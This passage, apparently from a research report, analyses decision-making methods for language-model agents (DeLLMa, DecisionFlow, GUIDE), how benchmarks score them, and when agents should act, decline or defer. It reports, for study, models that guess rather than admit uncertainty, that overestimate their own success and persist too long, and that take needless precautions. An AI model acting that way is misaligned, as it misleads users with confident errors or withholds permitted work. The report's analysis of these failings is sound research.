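Errors accumulate across the four steps. If mistakes in each step were independent, all four would be right in about 66% of cases, close to the overall figure. The model tended to assign poor values and to discard too much. In one case, it gave a civilian a lower score for overall benefit than an officer, even though saving the civilian could have yielded information to prevent further attacks on a city.

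In another mistake, the model correctly calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 for two strategies but then chose the one with the lower total. DeLLMa cannot make this mistake, because a program picks the maximum.

### What ranks leave out

Neither DeLLMa nor DecisionFlow has been tried on a problem like the file example, where one outcome is rare and very bad. The following is an original calculation, not a published result. The example has three different outcomes, which anyone would rank in the same order:

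| Outcome | Utility | Utility on a scale from 0 to 1 | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, backup exists | +10 | 1 | 1 |
| Archived | +6 | 0.992 | 0.5 |
| Deleted, no backup | −500 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is 95% confident in the backup, deleting the folder has an expected utility of 0.95 on either scale. Archiving it is worth 0.992 with the true utilities but only 0.5 with evenly spaced scores, so an agent that relies on the ranks deletes the folder. It would do so at any confidence above 50%, although the correct threshold is 99.2%. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not prevent this mistake.

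Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve the problem. If the LLM compares each pair of outcomes once and always answers correctly, a fit with the usual penalty spaces the three utilities evenly. With many sampled states, the spacing depends on how often each outcome appears in the sample, not on the size of the loss.

No other way of processing the ranks would be reliable either. Reducing the loss from −500 to −50 changes which action is best at 95% confidence but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a method that uses only the ranking and the probabilities must get one of the two cases wrong.

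Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result about training language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. No method that uses only data on which of two responses people prefer can always find the best model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 points, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. The Bradley–Terry model cannot capture the difference in importance, because people prefer the corrected text nearly every time, whether the correction fixes a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice.

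*ResponseRank* (2025), a study of learning the strength of preferences, notes, however, that a Bradley–Terry model can learn a good deal about distances from comparisons alone. This can work when people sometimes disagree or change their minds, because they do so more often when two options are close. But in the file example, nobody would hesitate between an archived folder and a lost one, so the comparisons would not show how far apart they are.

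DecisionFlow would also have trouble with this case, because its range of weights is too narrow. Suppose it scores deleting 1 for space freed and 0.95 for safety, and archiving 0.6 for space freed and 1 for safety. Safety would need 51 times the weight of space to reproduce the utilities in the table. But weights run from 0 to 1 and must exceed 0.3 to pass the triage cutoff, so one passing weight can be at most about three times another. If safety has a weight of 1 and space just passes the cutoff, the agent deletes whenever its confidence in a backup is above 88%. If space falls below the cutoff, the agent never deletes, even at 99.9% confidence. The model could avoid this by giving a 95% chance of a backup a very low safety score, but choosing that score would require knowing the stakes already.

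### Putting the stakes back

The simplest remedy is to state the costs. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the preferences alone. However, the payments were hypothetical and the stakes were small. People may find it much harder to put a price on losing a company's records.

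A user can also compare gambles. Suppose the agent asks whether the user would accept a 1% risk of losing the files in return for the extra disk space. Refusing implies that archiving is worth more than 0.99 on the scale from 0 to 1. A user with the utilities in the table would refuse a 1% risk but accept a 0.5% risk, so two questions place archiving between 0.99 and 0.995. The user still only says which option is better, but the agent can infer the stakes because the options include probabilities. The answers may be unreliable, since small probabilities are hard to judge.

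The third option is a hard constraint, such as never deleting a folder without a confirmed backup. This needs no utilities and protects the files even if the model misjudges everything else. But when the evidence is very strong, the constraint can rule out the better action. At 99.9% confidence, an agent that archives anyway scores about 3.5 points less per folder, on average, than one that deletes. That loss seems acceptable if nobody trusts the agent to tell 99.9% from 99%. The main limitation of constraints is that someone has to think of the disaster in advance. For ordinary trade-offs, such as storage fees against the time it takes to restore a file, stated costs are more useful.

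### Whose utility is it?

DeLLMa takes no further input from the farmer after receiving the goal. The utilities come from a language model's prediction of what someone with that goal would prefer. This does little harm when the goal is profit, because the farmer and the model can check the result against the same revenue figures. It is riskier when the answer depends on the person. For example, a model cannot infer from a folder's name whether its owner would miss the files.

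Consistent rankings are not evidence that the model has the user's utilities, because the model may be ranking by its own preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' own choices predicted 94% of their other choices. Users' choices are also limited evidence of their utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different utilities can explain the same choice if the beliefs also differ. For example, a user who deletes a folder may not care about the files, or may know that a backup exists.

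GUIDE (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) recommends investment portfolios. Each portfolio has known features, such as volatility, fees and expected return. GUIDE combines these into broader dimensions, such as tolerance for risk, and calculates a portfolio's utility as a weighted sum of its scores on them. The weights represent how much the user cares about each dimension. They are unknown at first, so GUIDE asks the user questions to learn them.

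GUIDE therefore keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as the user answers questions. If the user prefers one portfolio to another, the sets that predicted this preference become more probable and the others less so. GUIDE calculates these predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula. It can also ask which of two dimensions matters more, ask about firm rules, and interpret free text. At each turn, it picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the user would rank the portfolios, with some adjustments to avoid repetitive or unproductive questions.

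Before it asks the first question, GUIDE uses a survey of the US population to roughly estimate what investors want. A program finds patterns in the survey, such as older investors having shorter time horizons, and a developer can accept, edit or reject each one. This gives GUIDE a better starting point, but it also means the first recommendations partly reflect what similar people prefer.

When it stops asking, GUIDE averages each portfolio's utility over the candidate weights and recommends the one with the highest average. Averaging can change the choice when the stakes are unclear. In the file example, suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user could recreate the files (a loss of −50) and a 20% chance that they are irreplaceable (−500). At 95% confidence in the backup, deleting is worth 7 in the first case and −15.5 in the second, for a weighted average of 2.5. Archiving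 is worth 6, so the agent should archive, even though deleting is better under the user's most likely preferences. It should delete only if it is more than about 95.6% sure that the user could recreate the files.

In GUIDE, a soft rule makes conflicting candidate weights less likely, while a hard rule removes any portfolio that breaks it, regardless of its score. GUIDE can also ask whether a rule is absolute or just a tendency. If the user's choices keep breaking a hard rule, GUIDE downgrades it. That makes sense for an investor who claims never to accept high fees and then repeatedly does, but it would be a bad idea for a rule against deleting files without a backup, because a few careless choices could remove the protection.

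Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five types of investor and a catalogue of 75 portfolios, running each type 50 times. They measured regret relative to the best portfolio for each investor. OPEN and PEBOL are earlier systems that also learn preferences by asking questions:

| System | Regret after 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
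| GUIDE, pairwise comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Most of the advantage over the earlier systems came from the survey data and the search for relevant dimensions. The wider range of questions helped slightly at first, but regret more than doubled between the fifth and fifteenth questions. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions made a good estimate worse. They argue that GUIDE would normally have stopped by then, since it has a stopping rule that the test did not use.

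Claude Sonnet 5 played the investors, using hidden utilities that were weighted sums of portfolio features. GUIDE assumes nearly the same form, which makes the test easier than it would be with real investors, who may contradict themselves or have no settled view. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct their preferences as well as elicit them. If users do construct their preferences this way, the questions may influence the answers, and there may be no fixed utility for GUIDE to find.

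GUIDE also models uncertainty only about what the user wants, and takes the features of each portfolio as known. An agent clearing a disk would need to average over both what the user might want and whether the backup exists.

Users have limited patience for questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a method that stops asking once the possible loss from a wrong recommendation is probably within a limit the user sets. In simulations with a single limit, it stopped before its maximum number of questions in 28–70% of runs, and it asked more when the answers were noisier.

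An agent can learn preferences this way and still choose from fixed information if it asks its questions early enough. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that other applications could reuse the profile that GUIDE builds. An agent that clears disks at night, when nobody is available, could ask during the day which kinds of files are hard to replace and save the answers to consult later. It would still have to decide whether an answer about last month's folders applies to a new folder.

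## What the benchmark tests of DeLLMa and DecisionFlow show

In tests by their designers, models using DeLLMa or DecisionFlow chose correctly far more often than the same models with ordinary prompts. Both papers used the same two sets of problems, about fruit and stocks, and DecisionFlow added a third about medical triage. All the models tested have long been superseded. The fruit and stock problems also provide much less evidence than one would expect from their number.

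### Seven fruits and seven stocks

In the fruit problems, the model uses the September 2021 report to advise the farmer choosing among some or all of seven fruits: apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears. The correct answer is the option that earned the most revenue per acre in 2022.

In the stock problems, an investor has $10,000 to put into one stock on 1 December 2023 and will sell it on 29 December. The choices come from AMD, Disney, GameStop, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. The prompt includes 24 months of prices but no news. The correct answer is the stock with the highest return.

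Liu and colleagues made one problem from every possible set of two or more of the seven options. This gives 120 problems: 21 with two options, 35 with three, 35 with four, 21 with five, seven with six and one with all seven. Someone choosing at random would get about 36 right on average, or 30.4%. This calculation and the others below about the 120 problems were made for this report and are not published results.

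### DeLLMa against ordinary prompts

Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa with three simpler ways of using GPT-4. A zero-shot prompt gives the model the problem and asks for a choice. Self-consistency asks the same question five times and takes the most common answer. Their chain-of-thought version asks the model to identify the unknown factors, estimate how likely they are, and then decide. The last two rows below show the two versions of DeLLMa, one that uses every pair in a ranking and one that uses only the top choice.

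| Method, with GPT-4 | Fruit | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (calculated) | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Zero-shot | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Self-consistency | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Chain of thought | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| DeLLMa, all pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| DeLLMa, top choice only | 66.7% | 62.5% |

The comparison with chain-of-thought is the most informative, because that prompt also has the model reason about unknown factors and their likelihood. The prompt helped a little with fruit and not at all with stocks, so most of DeLLMa's gain seems to come from ranking specific outcomes and having a program combine the rankings. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 did nearly as well with equal probabilities.

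Asking GPT-4 five times didn't help because it usually gave the same answer each time. In the 29 problems with five or more fruits, its zero-shot answers were never right, while random choice would get five or six right. This would be expected if GPT-4 picked the same fruit whenever it was an option and that fruit turned out to be a poor choice.

DeLLMa also did poorly on long lists of fruit. With all pairs, it solved 16 of the 21 problems with five fruits but only one of the eight with six or seven. With stocks, it solved seven of the eight largest problems. On the whole, DeLLMa's advantage is greatest with larger sets of options, as Liu and colleagues write, but this doesn't hold for the longest lists of fruit.

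DeLLMa was more accurate with more samples. It got 60.0% of the fruit problems right with 16 sampled states per action, and its best result with 64 was 73.3%. For a choice among four fruits, going from 16 to 64 samples raises the number of model calls from three to ten and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5,200 to 20,600. A zero-shot prompt uses about 500 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering:

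| | Fruit | Stocks | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa with GPT-4, best results | 73.3% | 64.2% | $0.09–0.37 |
| o1-preview, zero-shot | 33.3% | 35.0% | $0.21 |

The o1-preview model did only slightly better than random choice. At the time, this was reasonable evidence that general reasoning ability did not produce good choices on these problems, but it is weak evidence about current reasoning models, which are several generations newer. The test also somewhat favoured DeLLMa, because it compared DeLLMa's best configuration with a single plain prompt.

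### DecisionFlow on the same problems

Chen and colleagues ran DecisionFlow with five models. For each model and dataset, the table compares DecisionFlow with the best-performing of the three ordinary methods.

| Model | Fruit: best ordinary prompt | Fruit: DecisionFlow | Stocks: best ordinary prompt | Stocks: DecisionFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 72.2% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 63.3% |
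| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.3% | 70.8% | 20.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 | 38.3% | 74.5% | 27.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 76.7% | 27.5% | 64.7% |

DecisionFlow was better in nine of the ten comparisons. With GPT-4, it also beat the published DeLLMa scores by about four percentage points on each dataset, or roughly five problems out of 120.

DecisionFlow's accuracy on the fruit problems depended heavily on how many attributes it kept. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 76.7% with the top three attributes for each fruit, 52.5% with the top two and 59.2% with all of them. Chen and colleagues report the best setting on the same problems they used to compare the settings, so 76.7% probably overestimates accuracy on new problems. Accuracy on stocks was less sensitive, falling only from 64.7% to 60.8% with both the scoring and the filtering removed, so neither step can explain most of the gain over ordinary prompts.

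Some of the figures are also unreliable. GPT-4o with chain of thought scores 56.7% on fruit in the main results but 31.7% in the breakdown by number of options. The breakdown for stocks contains an identical row, which suggests a copying mistake. If 31.7% is right, the best ordinary prompt for GPT-4o on fruit is zero-shot, at about 50%.

### Medical triage

In the triage problems, a medic can usually help only one of two patients. The prompt names a value that should guide the choice, such as fairness or continuing to care for existing patients, and says whether the choice should reflect a high or low degree of it. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a system for steering models towards particular values, notes that such cases often have no single correct answer. The answer key therefore records the option that fits the instruction rather than the one with the highest expected utility.

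The original dataset had 62 scenarios and covered six values. Chen and colleagues revised it, had GPT-4o write ten variations of each scenario, and selected the 200 best by hand.

| Method | Told to show a high degree | Told to show a low degree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.5% | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, DecisionFlow | 77.7% | 55.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
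| GPT-4o, self-consistency | 89.0% | 49.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o, DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.3% |

GPT-4's zero-shot average is what a model would score by ignoring the instruction. A model that picks the fair option 85.5% of the time, whatever the prompt asks for, is right in 85.5% of the "high" cases and 14.5% of the "low" ones. DecisionFlow improved on this by making the models respond more to the instruction, but with Llama 3.1 it beat self-consistency by only 0.4 points. GPT-4o wrote the variations, so they may have been easier for it than for the other models.

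Chen and colleagues split the work between two models to find out which part matters most. Their results suggest that scoring and reasoning matter more than extracting information, although they conclude that extraction is fundamental. When the small Qwen2.5 7B model did everything, the average was 68.4%. Using GPT-4o for scoring and reasoning raised it to 76.5%, and using it for extraction as well added less than three points. This agrees with their human check, in which scoring and filtering was the least accurate step.

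### DeLLMa's collapse on GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues copied DeLLMa's GPT-4 scores from the original paper, but for GPT-4o they needed new ones. The results were dramatically worse:

| | Fruit | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa with GPT-4, all pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| DeLLMa with GPT-4o, all pairs | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa with GPT-4o, top choice only | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow with GPT-4o | 76.7% | 64.7% |

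GPT-4o, the newer model, scored 50.8% on the fruit task with a zero-shot prompt, which was better than GPT-4 did with the same prompt. GPT-4o did worse using DeLLMa with all pairs than with the zero-shot prompt, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why when they discuss their results.

One possible cause is a fault in the rerun. DeLLMa needs the model to rank 32 numbered combinations in a fixed format, and Liu and colleagues developed the prompts with older models. If GPT-4o returned incomplete lists, or the program misread them, the fitted utilities would be mostly noise and accuracy would fall to about 30%, which is close to what happened. It is less likely that the rankings were completely reversed, because that would turn good judgements into bad ones and push the score well below chance. When DeLLMa used only the top choice, it did better on fruit, as one would expect if the lower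 ranks were noise, but worse on stocks.

GPT-4o may also have ranked the outcomes badly, for example by preferring rising prices to high revenue, as GPT-4 did in the apple and grapefruit problem. Another possible explanation is that researchers often spend more effort on their own method than on a competitor's. Chen and colleagues adjusted DecisionFlow's cutoff for these problems, but it is unclear whether they adjusted anything in DeLLMa. We cannot tell which explanation is right without the model's actual rankings. DeLLMa's result did not carry over from one OpenAI model to the next, so it may not carry over to a model from 2026 either.

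### Why 120 problems are not 120 pieces of evidence

The problems also overlap heavily, which makes a collapse this large less surprising. All 120 fruit problems depend on how the same seven fruits ranked in one year. The best fruit appears in 63 of the problems and is the right answer to all 63. The second-best fruit is the right answer to the 31 problems that include it but not the best one.

| What a method knows | Correct out of 120 | Accuracy |
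|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it guesses | 36.4 on average | 30.4% |
| The best item, but it is wrong whenever that item is missing | 63 | 52.5% |
| The best item, and it guesses whenever that item is missing | 82.3 on average | 68.6% |
| The whole order, except that it swaps the top two | 88 | 73.3% |
| The best two items, but it is wrong whenever both are missing | 94 | 78.3% |

An investor who knew only which stock would rise most, and otherwise guessed, would be expected to beat every DeLLMa score on stocks. DecisionFlow beats that expected score only with Llama 3.1 and, narrowly, with Qwen2.5 14B. A method that ranks all seven items correctly except for swapping the top two gets 32 problems wrong, which lowers its score by 27 percentage points. Most of the differences between versions of DeLLMa and DecisionFlow are smaller than this.

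The overlap also makes high scores by luck much more likely. Suppose a model ranks the seven fruits at random and always picks the highest-ranked fruit available. Its average score is still 30.4%, but it has about an 18% chance of scoring 52.5% or more, and a 5.5% chance of reaching DeLLMa's 70%. If it picked at random in each problem, its chance of reaching even 52.5% would be less than one in a million. Scores vary so much more with a fixed ranking that, for such a model, the 120 problems are about as informative as five independent ones.

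DeLLMa sampled and ranked outcomes again for each problem, and its choices were not fully consistent, so it did not follow one fixed order. But it used the same report, prices and model throughout, so its mistakes were surely related. The number of independent tests is therefore between five and 120, probably nearer five. DeLLMa's good results on two unrelated datasets strengthen the evidence, as do the gains Liu and colleagues found on fruit with Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. However, the tests with those models used the same fruits, so they don't add data from another season.

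### Judgement and luck

Both datasets count a choice as correct only if it turned out best, in one year for fruit and one month for stocks. Liu and colleagues publish three problems that GPT-4 got wrong with a zero-shot prompt and DeLLMa got right. The earlier revenue figures here come from multiplying the prices and yields in the prompts:

| Zero-shot choice | Its earlier revenue per acre | Correct answer | Its earlier revenue per acre |
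|---|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit | $11,119 | Apples | $4,636 |
| Lemons | $9,972 | Pears | $8,814 |
| Grapes | $6,283 | Avocados | $6,974 |

Only the third choice was clearly poor, because GPT-4 never did the multiplication and assumed that grapes earned more. For the first choice, grapefruit had earned far more, and the summary in the prompt warned that apple prices might fall. A sensible adviser with that information would have recommended grapefruit, but the scoring counts that choice as an error.

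The task is also somewhat unrealistic as a farming decision. The goal in the prompt is to maximize profit, but the answer key uses revenue and ignores costs. New fruit trees normally take several years to produce a full crop, so next year's prices matter much less to a real farmer than they do in this task.

Liu and colleagues also report how much each choice earned as a share of the best possible amount, and DeLLMa led the other methods on fruit by this measure too. This measure is fairer than counting correct answers because a choice that earns almost the best amount gets almost full credit. But it still depends on how a single season turned out.

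The models may also have seen the answers in training. Liu and colleagues chose December 2023 for the stocks partly so that GPT-4 could not have seen the prices, but the fruit data are from 2022, before the release of any model they tested. GPT-4 probably didn't benefit much, since its zero-shot score was below chance. Llama 3.1 is more likely to have benefited. Meta released it in July 2024, and although it was one of the smallest models in the DecisionFlow tests, it had the best stock scores both with DecisionFlow and with a zero-shot prompt. But its zero-shot choice was wrong when all seven stocks were available, so it had not simply memorised the winner. Both sets of answers were available for years before the release of any 2026 model, so rerunning the old problems on these models would partly test their memory.

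### Newer models and better tests

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of DeLLMa or DecisionFlow on a 2026 model. The closest recent comparison is for IDEA, which got 78.6% of two-way decisions right with Qwen-3-32B, about five points more than simply asking the same model. He and colleagues report that on the same five datasets, GPT-5.2 got 77.9% and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 got 68.1%. IDEA therefore only brought Qwen level with GPT-5.2, a stronger model. This result may not apply to choices among seven fruits, but it suggests that structured methods are unlikely to gain 40 points over a plain prompt with current models.

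Another approach is to train models specifically for decisions. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares several such models with general language models. The paper's own best model, with 27 billion parameters, got 79.2% of decisions right, and its stated probabilities were off by about 1.5 percentage points on average. The strongest decision models matched the accuracy of language models that reason before answering and gave more accurate probabilities. The tests included two GPT-6 models but didn't request reasoning from them, so the results don't show how well those models can do.

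Other recent tests avoid the problem of hindsight by using small artificial situations in which a program can calculate the best action. In the file example, an agent that deletes a folder when the true chance of a backup is 95% has an expected loss of 21.5 points compared with archiving. This score, called regret in expectation, is the same whether or not a backup turns out to exist.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of scoring in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for a decision about a new case. They built the tables so that the correct probability was known, and repeated each problem with nine different sets of costs. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they could reason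 first. Their decisions showed some regret with three features and more with five.

The outcome in these tables depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt did not mention this. When Sun and colleagues instead calculated the correct probabilities from the specific features, the models' regret fell, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable readings of the data.

Calculating the optimum also shows how much success is possible. In one game, players collect evidence about which of several buttons is biased and then choose one. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that a perfect player succeeds only 67.8% of the time, because the evidence is sometimes misleading. A score of 65% is therefore close to the best possible, though it would look mediocre without that figure. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the fruit or stock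 problems. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), a study of when agents should look up records, also reports the optimal strategy's success rate in the same simulated worlds the agents faced, along with the regret of each step.

The fruit and stock problems also lack the most direct check of whether a method uses utilities properly, which is to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. Yamin, Fernandes and Koch (2026) run this check across 20 datasets in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, varying only the utilities and the wording. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty for a wrong answer.

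None of these tests includes DeLLMa or DecisionFlow, and the artificial ones leave out the hard step of inferring what might be true from ordinary text. A good test of the two systems would need realistic documents from dozens of separate seasons or markets, all more recent than the models' training data. It would also need to compare each system with a plain prompt to the same current model.

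## Acting, declining or handing over

An agent that cannot gather more information can usually still decline to act or defer the decision to someone else. Decision theory treats declining and deferring as ordinary actions. Each has a utility in every state, and the agent should choose one only if it has a higher expected utility than acting.

Declining to act usually has drawbacks. An agent that leaves every folder alone loses no files, but the disk may fill up overnight and stop the company's other programs. Handing the decision to a person takes up their time, delays the work, and helps only if they are likely to choose better than the agent.

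### The threshold for acting

Suppose that success earns 1 point, failure costs c points and declining earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, acting has an expected utility of p − (1 − p)c. This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, so the agent should act only if

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of failure (c) | Act only if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

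The file example follows the same rule, with archiving in place of declining. There c is 126.5, which gives the same threshold as before, about 99.2%.

If declining earns d points instead of nothing, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(1 + c). When c is 9 and declining loses half a point (d = −0.5), the agent should act if its probability of being right is above 85%, instead of 90%.

The agent may also be able to hand the task to a person, who would succeed with probability q. If handing over loses k points through time and delay, the agent should keep the task rather than hand it over when p > q − k/(1 + c). With c = 9, a person who succeeds 98% of the time and a handover penalty of 0.3, the agent should keep the task if its own chance of success is above 95%. With c = 99, the threshold rises to 97.7%, because the handover penalty matters less when failure is penalized so heavily. However, handing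 over then has an expected utility of 0.98 − 0.02 × 99 − 0.3 = −1.3. Neither the agent nor the person should attempt the task unless one of them has a better than 99% chance of success.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading gives zero points to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing, however unsure it is.

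Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. The tenth gives some credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. An agent that reports being stuck there gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring can make models more likely to guess.

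The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when it is more than 90% confident, the tester deducts 9 points for an error and tells the model so. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested an equivalent scheme, which gives credit for declining, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

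They also tested having the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but the model would score worse in a ranking by accuracy.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis does penalise errors in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets c to 1 and the threshold to 50%. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. A model that always declines when it doesn't know would have a rate of zero.

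| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum (calculated) | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the figure for Astra comes from its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The figure for Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, both the highest on the test. These imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

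Fable 5.2 leads because it answers the most questions correctly, although it gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest instead of declining. Whether it is the better choice depends on c. If each error subtracted 9 points instead of 1, its score would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A hypothetical model that answered only half the questions correctly but had a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on 2% of the questions and score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32.

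But a low rate isn't enough by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses.

### Predicting one's own success

An agent that decides whether to take on a task must judge its own ability, which is different from knowing whether it remembers a fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models do this in three experiments on programming tasks. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

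In the first experiment, each model was given 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in separate sessions. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

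A model can overestimate its chances of success and still give lower estimates for harder tasks. To measure this, Barkan and colleagues calculated how often a model gave a higher estimate to a task it solved than to one it failed. Random estimates would do so half the time, and most models did better than that. Ranking tasks correctly is useful because a program can correct estimates that are uniformly too high, but it cannot recover a ranking that is missing from them.

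The second experiment added money. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for a single Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

To build the contracts, the researchers collected 271 tasks that all their original models could solve and 193 that none could. They then made one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all the contracts were solvable. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. These tasks were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary ones, because the researchers left out tasks that only some models could solve.

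The models differed greatly in what they learned. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered. Its profits rose mainly because it took fewer bad contracts, not because it had become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved their profits substantially. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after it had been shown that it failed half the time.

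The third experiment used longer tasks, 499 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models could use up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they failed. An agent that used these overconfident estimates to decide when to give up would tend to persist too long.

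Models that reasoned before answering did no better in this third test. The researchers had switched off hidden reasoning in the first two tests so that a model couldn't solve the task before stating its odds.

### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came from poor beliefs. In the first of two supporting checks on the contract data, they grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a threshold in each group that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a threshold.

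For the second, they worked out the utility of money that each threshold implied and found that more money always had a higher utility. But this check could not have failed. At the threshold p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × (utility gained with another $1) = (1 − p) × (utility lost with $1 less)

Both sides have the same sign for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so if more money has a higher utility at one point on the scale, it must at every point.

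The evidence for rationality therefore comes from the first check. But in that check the models stated their odds and, immediately after, their decision in one short reply. They may have chosen a decision to match the odds they had just written, or picked odds to fit a decision they were already inclined to make. Researchers have since tested the link between stated beliefs and actions more directly in medical tasks.

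The thresholds were also too high. The prompt's instruction was to maximise profit, which means accepting any contract with a better than 50% chance of success, but the models usually required better odds. Economists call this risk aversion. It would have reduced the profits of a well-calibrated model, but here it partly offset the inflated estimates. It also explains why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's confidence led it to decline so many more contracts.

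### The price of overconfidence

The same error in a probability can be trivial or disastrous, depending on the stakes. Suppose the true chance of a backup in the file example is 95%, but the agent puts it at 99.5%. The agent then follows the expected-utility rule correctly and deletes the folder, which is on average 21.5 units worse than archiving it.

In the contract experiment, an error of the same size would hardly matter. If a model had a 47% chance of solving a task and estimated that chance at 51.5%, it would accept and lose 6 cents on average.

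The loss also depends on whether the error crosses the threshold. If the true chance is 95% and the agent says 99%, it still archives and loses nothing. Underconfidence does much less harm in this example. If the true chance is 99.9% and the agent says 95%, it archives and gives up about 3.5 units. Lowering an agent's stated confidence before an irreversible step would therefore make sense, even at the risk of lowering it too far.

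### Relying on an imperfect partner

Models can be overconfident, but in two benchmarks from October 2026 they also took precautions they didn't need. Telling agents to hold back more often therefore may not help.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models rely on partners to the right degree. Each of its 324 scenarios has three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work or pay for a safer alternative. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities and costs. A program works through every possible sequence of events and finds the action with the lowest expected total cost.

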